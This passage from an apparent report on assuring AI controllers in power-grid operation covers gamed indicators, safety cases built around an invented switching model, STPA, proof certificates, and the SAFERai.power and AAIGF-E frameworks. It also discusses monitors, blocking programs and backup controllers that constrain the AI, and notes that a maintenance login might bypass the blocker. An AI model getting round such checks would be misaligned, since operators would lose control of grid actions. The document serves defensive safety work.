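Planners can use small disturbances to test the model. If a simulation predicts that a fault will disconnect 200 megawatts and the real fault disconnects 500, they should find out why and keep more headroom until they do. The Iberian panel wants a standard procedure for saving a common European grid model immediately after a major event, so that investigators in different countries can simulate the same situation. An inaccurate model can still be useful for comparing the grid before and after a change if its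 error is similar in both cases, but it can't show a danger it leaves out.

Much of the necessary data belongs to someone else. According to pv magazine, two inverter manufacturers volunteered data that helped the Iberian panel study rooftop solar. The panel recommended permanent data-sharing rules so that legal negotiations do not delay future investigations, according to Power Magazine. A monthly comparison would need much of the same information, but before anything went wrong.

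Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that grid companies should share, online and in real time, the models that define safe operation. Several of these researchers work for grid operators, which makes the proposal more credible, but that does not settle who would pay or who would be liable for a wrong entry. A complete register would also help an attacker find the software that controls the most power. One regional body could hold the details and give companies only the totals they need. In North America, the reliability coordinators are an obvious choice, but they would have to do the work themselves. NERC found that in 2003 MISO, one of these coordinators, had delegated substantial parts of its oversight to the companies in its area.

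### Indicators that become targets

Once an indicator affects who may build or sell something, companies have a reason to improve the number without making the grid safer. A developer could split a large project into parts that each fall below a threshold. A vendor could sell the same software under two names so that neither reaches the limit on shared megawatts. A grid company could simply raise a line's rating by 10%, which would reduce a loading of 70% to 63.6% even though the line would carry as much power as before.

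A higher rating may be justified, but someone has to check the assumptions behind it. The task force found that FirstEnergy calculated many of its summer ratings by assuming a wind of 1.9 metres per second. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was at most 0.6 metres per second. The three lines failed because the trees were too tall, not because the wind was low, but any line whose rating depended on the assumed wind would have had less headroom than calculated.

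Companies can also meet a target while neglecting what it doesn't measure. Spain's 75% rule for voltage control, for example, did not cover the speed of response. If a regulator replaced that rule with a test of speed, some other weakness might go unmeasured. According to Power Magazine, the Iberian panel told regulators that having rules is not enough and that they must also monitor whether the rules work.

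Using several indicators makes manipulation harder, because splitting a project does not reduce the load on the line and renaming software does not change its checksum. Auditors could also pick some sites at random and compare the equipment with the register. After every significant disturbance, engineers could check whether the indicators had given any warning. If the indicators repeatedly failed to do so, the company would need to replace them, even if every value had stayed within its limit.

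## Safety cases for AI in grid operation

A company deciding whether to let an AI system act on the grid needs reasons that other people can check. It can set these out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases for AI are much newer than these cases for ordinary equipment.

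### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the controller never opens more than three couplers at once". Evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

People often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the safety claim because it seems obvious. Suppose a controller passes 500 tests on a simulator. Those results are evidence about the real grid only if the simulator behaves like the grid, the tested situations resemble the ones the controller will meet, and the company installs the version it tested. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

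Engineers therefore split the top claim into sub-claims that are narrow enough to test. Many also record specific reasons why a claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters. For example, the simulator might leave out rooftop solar panels. The company can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the doubt. Answered defeaters stay in the document so that later reviewers can judge the answers.

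A safety case can cover more than a review of one software version because its writers have to describe the setting in which the software will run. But they also choose how much of that setting to include. A vendor could write a sound case for its own software while assuming that the rest of the grid behaves well. Dai and colleagues treat assurance as a property of the deployed system. The system's actions must remain feasible when conditions change, people must be able to detect problems and recover from them, and records must allow an audit. A system with a very accurate model could still fail any of these requirements.

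### A safety case for the switching model

Suppose a grid company has used the trained switching model for two years as a source of advice. It now wants the model to operate couplers without waiting for an operator. The company, its limits and all the figures are invented. The limits are:

- The model may operate couplers at six named substations, with at most three open at a time.
- It may take one action every ten minutes.
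- Conventional software must simulate each action first. No line may exceed 95% of its rating after the worst single outage.
- A separate program with fixed rules blocks any command that breaks these limits.

The top claim is that, within these limits, the model will leave the grid unable to withstand a single failure at most once in 50 years. Somebody has to choose that rate, because the engineers can't derive it from the tests.

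| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model cannot exceed its limits | Tests that send every kind of forbidden command to the blocking program | A maintenance login might bypass the program |
| 2. Its permitted actions leave the grid secure | 3,000 replays of past situations; a simulation before each action | The model and the simulation use the same breaker readings |
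| 3. Operators can stop it safely | Drills on a simulated, heavily loaded grid | The operators knew that a drill was coming |
| 4. It does not combine dangerously with other controllers | Joint simulations with neighbouring companies | One neighbour has not disclosed its settings |
| 5. The other four sub-claims stay true over time | Monthly comparisons with the reference state; checksums of the model | Nobody records new rooftop solar in the area |

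The second row shows how a doubt can change the decision. In the replays, engineers check 3,000 actions with their most detailed simulation and find none insecure. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. The model takes 400 actions a year, so it could choose up to 0.4 insecure actions a year. If the simulation before each action catches 95% of them, at that rate one gets through about every 50 years, which just meets the top claim.

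But a wrong breaker reading would mislead both the model and the simulation. If such readings caused 20% of the insecure actions, the simulation would miss 24% of all insecure actions instead of 5%, and one would get through about every ten years. With separate sensors, the same wrong reading might mislead both in only 5% of insecure actions, and one would get through about every 26 years. To reach one in 50 years, the company would also have to halve the number of actions or complete 6,000 replays without finding an insecure action.

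Even these figures are probably optimistic. Many past days resemble each other, so 3,000 replays contain far fewer than 3,000 independent situations.

### Evidence about other controllers

The fourth sub-claim is the hardest to support, because other companies hold much of the evidence. Timing alone can cause an overload. For example, at 2.00 p.m. the simulation shows that a switching action would raise a line's loading after the worst outage from 88% to 93%. At 2.01, a neighbour's controller checks its own action, which would add 8 percentage points to the same line. The result is 96%, below the neighbour's limit of 100%, so the controller goes ahead. At 2.02, the switching model carries out its action, and the loading after the worst outage reaches 101%.

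Both checks were correct when the software made them. The companies could have prevented the conflict with a shared list on which each controller reserves headroom before it acts. The neighbour's software would then have started from 93%, calculated 101% and rejected its own action.

Such rules will probably remain necessary for some time, even as training improves. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini et al., 2026) is a benchmark in which several learning agents share the operation of a simulated grid. Current methods struggled with coordination under partial information, long-term goals and hard physical limits. The task would be harder on a real grid, where the controllers may also come from rival vendors and pursue different goals.

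### Finding unsafe control actions

A list of sub-claims is only as good as its authors' idea of what might go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to search for dangers systematically. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in general, and she and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
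2. They draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

For the switching model, one loss is a blackout, and a grid that no longer meets the N-1 criterion is in a state that could lead to one. The control structure includes the model, the blocking program, the operator, the couplers and the sensors. It should also include the neighbour's controllers, because they affect the same lines.

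In the third step, engineers examine four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "open the coupler", they might find these:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The model leaves the coupler closed when a line will overload within minutes and nothing else can relieve it |
| It gives the command | The model opens the coupler while maintenance has left one side of the substation with a single supply line |
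| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model opens this coupler before it closes another, so one line briefly carries the whole flow |
| The effect ends too soon or lasts too long | The model keeps the coupler open into the evening, after the flows have reversed |

In the fourth step, the engineers look for causes. In the maintenance example, the outage list may be out of date, or a crew may have started early. The engineers then turn each cause into a requirement. The model might have to compare the outage list with breaker readings from separate sensors, and leave the coupler as it is if the two don't match.

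Studies of equipment failure would probably miss some of these cases, because they can happen without anything breaking. In the conflict at 2.02 p.m., both controllers, both simulations and all the sensors worked. In STPA, the switching action would count as a command given too late, after the grid had changed, and the resulting requirement would be to repeat the simulation just before acting.

The method produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether the model meets the target of once in 50 years. If engineers leave a neighbour's controller out of the diagram, they will not find the dangers that controller creates. The safety case should therefore include the claim that the diagram is complete and record the doubts about that claim.

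### Events that reopen the case

The company should decide in advance what would make its argument out of date.

| Event | What the company must redo |
|---|---|
| The checksum shows that the model's weights have changed | The replays and the joint simulations |
| The model gets more substations, faster actions or less supervision | The whole case |
| A nearby controller enters service or changes version | The joint simulations |
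| A system-wide indicator, such as loading compared with the reference state, reaches its limit | Sub-claims 2 and 4 |
| Measured flows differ from simulated ones by more than 5% three times in a month | The grid model and everything that relies on it |
| Operators take more than two minutes to stop the model in a drill | Sub-claim 3 |

Dai and colleagues define a system's autonomy by six measurable dimensions, which make a useful checklist for the second row. They include the actions the system can take, how fast it takes them, how people can override it and how tight its limits are. A change in any of the six could undermine evidence the company collected earlier.

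When an event reopens the safety case, the model should go back to giving advice until the work is finished. Retraining is an exception, because the company can keep the old version in service while it tests the new one. Without this exception, four updates a year with three weeks of tests each would leave the model limited to giving advice for 12 weeks a year.

In the European Union, a vendor could reuse much of this material in its conformity assessment.

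### Safeguarded AI and mathematical proof

The replays in the invented case cover 3,000 situations, but a real grid can be in countless others. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output, a combination nobody had tested. He argues that critical infrastructure needs mathematical proof.

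At the time, Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In his proposal, experts and AI tools turn safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, into equations. An AI system must prove that its actions will keep the grid within these limits in every situation that a mathematical model of the grid allows. A separate program checks the proof before anyone installs the system. During operation, other software checks that the real grid still matches the model's assumptions.

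Finding such a proof for a neural network may be very hard. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, says it may not be tractable to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She proposes certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity W that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It is positive everywhere except at the desired state, and it always decreases:

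W(next state) < W(present state)

If the inequality holds for every state in a region, and the system can't leave the region, the controller always brings the grid back towards the desired state. An AI system can search for W, and a small, trusted program only has to check the inequality.

Ammann also describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that takes over when necessary. Engineers would certify how the three behave together. For the switching model, the backup could simply leave every coupler in its current position, provided the present layout is secure.

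The programme has since moved away from grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that part to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

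ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that a planned second round of funding for physical applications will not go ahead, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, made cybersecurity the programme's first focus but still lists energy dispatch, the scheduling of power stations, as a possible application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team of attackers would test the software. Some of this work could help electricity companies. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections that once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet. The firewall would make it harder for an attacker to send false commands to a substation, but it would not stop a legitimate controller from making a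 bad decision.

The clearest work on grids comes from SAGEflex, an ARIA project at Oxford on using AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this kind of AI. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026, including a trained controller that adjusts the power limits of an AI data centre's processors to help stabilise the grid's frequency.

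The other result is *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), a method for training a separate neural network for each device. In use, each device relies only on local measurements and does not communicate with the others, but during training the method uses a model of the local network's power flows to calculate the devices' effects. GradMAP therefore deals with the combined effect of many controllers, which most of the reviews described so far do not.

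Training against a network model teaches the devices to respect the limits in the situations they encounter in training, but it does not prove that they will do so in other situations. Neither PSAL Oxford nor ARIA lists a controller with a checked safety proof in use on a real grid.

### Why a proof is only as good as the grid model

ARIA explains that the programme's proof certificates are meant to show that a controller, combined with a model of its world, meets a specification. If the real grid differs from the model, the grid may exceed its limits even if the proof is mathematically correct.

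Take a trained voltage controller at one 400-kilovolt substation, with invented figures. The voltage must stay below 420 kilovolts. The controller may add at most 50 megavars of reactive power at once, and only while the voltage is below 414 kilovolts. The voltage rise is roughly

ΔV ≈ V × ΔQ / S

where V is the voltage, ΔQ is the added reactive power and S is the short-circuit capacity, which measures how firmly the grid holds the voltage at that point. With S at 5,000 megavolt-amperes, the largest rise is about 4 kilovolts, so the voltage cannot exceed about 418. This short calculation covers every permitted starting voltage, which no number of tests could do.

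Now suppose a nearby power station is out of service and S has fallen to 2,000. The same action could raise the voltage by about 10 kilovolts, to 424. A monitor could prevent this rise by estimating S continuously and suspending the controller when S falls below about 3,450, the lowest value at which the voltage would stay within the limit.

Other wrong assumptions are much harder to detect in time. The relay near Granada in 2025 cut off 355 megawatts of renewable generation when the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was only 417.9 kilovolts. If such a relay is close to the controller's substation, a permitted action could trigger it, and every measurement would match the model until it tripped. At a power factor of 0.98, those plants would have been absorbing about 72 megavars. Losing them would raise the voltage by another 6 kilovolts, to about 424, and might disconnect more plants.

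*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mistakes in research with language models. Omitting a constraint changes which plans count as feasible, and a grid model may contain the wrong connections between substations. A proof based only on power-flow calculations could rule out overloaded lines but not growing oscillations, because those calculations don't model oscillations.

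Proofs that are correct individually may also not hold when the controllers act together. Suppose that three of these controllers affect the same voltage, and each proof assumes that the other two do nothing. If all three act at once, the voltage could rise by about 12 kilovolts, to 426. Engineers could give each controller an allowance of 24 megavars, and each proof would assume that the other controllers stay within theirs. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions in this way. But on a grid with many owners, somebody would still have to divide up the allowances and make sure that no unlisted controller affects the same voltage.

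Ammann accepts that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. People also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the actual system. A checksum would show that the installed model is the one in the proof, but no similar test can show that the grid matches its description there.

### SAFERai.power and AAIGF-E

SAFERai.power is the initiative that EPRI announced in August 2026 to help utilities judge AI systems before they use them in grid operations. According to T&D World, it will produce three things:

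- a risk framework with failure modes, levels of autonomy, protective limits and tiers for different uses;
- evidence packages, which are templates for documenting risks, for both vendors and utilities;
- an open-source assessment toolkit.

Templates could supply much of the information for a safety case. Separate templates for vendors and utilities are useful because the vendor knows how it trained the model and the utility knows which lines the model will affect. Tiers would also require less evidence for a tool that sorts photographs of insulators than for one that operates switches.

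EPRI says that without a shared framework, every company has to invent its own approach. The initiative will build on existing standards, including NERC's security standards and the EU AI Act. Its more than 25 founding members include utilities, NERC, PJM, MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Some members sell AI and others want to use it, so a completed template from this group would still need an outside check.

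SAFERai.power appears to assess one AI application at a time. Its published descriptions concern readiness before deployment and do not mention a limit on the combined effect of many systems. Shared templates could make such a limit easier to set. If the templates recorded each system's software version and the megawatts it can affect, PJM or MISO could add up the figures for its region.

AAIGF-E, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector, is more detailed but has much less institutional support. Rana, an independent researcher, published it in April 2026 on SSRN, a repository for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. It contains 111 controls (required safeguards or procedures, such as keeping a log) in 11 domains and links them to existing standards for AI and industrial security.

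Rana says the framework covers AI for load forecasting, coordinating small energy resources, assessing possible failures, and supporting operators' decisions. It seems to apply mainly to individual AI systems. A company can use its list of 111 safeguards to find ones it has forgotten, but after completing the list, the company would still need to argue why those safeguards together make a system acceptably safe.

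| | What it offers | One system or many? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Proof that a controller stays within bounds in a model | Either, but many only if the model includes them | Focused on cybersecurity; grid research at Oxford |
| SAFERai.power | Risk framework, templates and toolkit | Apparently one application at a time | In development |
| AAIGF-E | 111 controls | Apparently one system at a time | Published paper |

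None of the three currently offers a ready method for the fourth sub-claim in the invented case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft was an old design without AI. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

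The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct, and that the safety case should have identified this danger. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that.

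BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team did not examine the reports properly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without adequate checks. The safety case therefore made things worse in one respect, because it gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

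A grid company could easily make the same mistake. After two years of advice from the switching model with no known errors, managers might set a date for letting it act and then ask engineers for a safety case. The engineers would naturally look for evidence that supports the date. But 800 recommendations without a known error are weaker evidence than they seem, because at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with an error rate of almost 0.4%, or about 1.5 insecure actions a year.

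Leveson, who developed STPA, made a related criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, so she recommended that engineers look for ways it is unsafe. AI tools could make this problem worse by producing hundreds of pages of plausible argument in minutes, far more than a regulator could read.

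### Independent challenge, open doubts and regular updates

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, with more input from the people who operate the equipment. For the switching model, that could mean a ten-page argument with links to the test results, written with help from control room staff.

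Independent reviewers can counter the tendency to confirm a decision already taken, but only if they actually examine the safety case. QinetiQ's role shows that hiring an outside adviser isn't enough. A company could test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. Suppose they find 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and about 8 are still undetected.

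Reviewers also need more than the successful tests. Meng and colleagues recommend keeping the original sources, the model's assumptions, the scripts and settings, and a record of who approved each step. They also recommend keeping failed runs, so that a reviewer can try to refute a conclusion. In the invented case, a reviewer who saw only the final 3,000 replays might not know that engineers had discarded 200 others because the calculation did not converge, and those 200 might be the most heavily loaded situations.

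Recording doubts makes it harder to mistake an unfinished safety case for a finished one. Each doubt should have an owner, a deadline and a description of what would settle it, and the first page should show how many remain open. If the Nimrod safety case had included such a page, the 40% of hazards still open would have been difficult to overlook. But if every open doubt blocks the project, engineers will be tempted not to write doubts down. It is probably better to let a named manager accept some open doubts, with reasons, than to require that all of them be settled.

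Regular updates address a different weakness, reliance on old evidence. The Nimrod's long service had reassured people, although its equipment was ageing and engineers had modified the aircraft over the years. On a grid, the events that reopen the case would prevent this. Updates can become routine paperwork too, especially if someone only changes the date and version number each quarter. To avoid this, the company could require each update to compare last quarter's predictions with what happened. If the engineers predicted that the simulation would block about two of the model's actions a month and it blocked 15, they would have to explain the difference before the model could keep its authority to switch.
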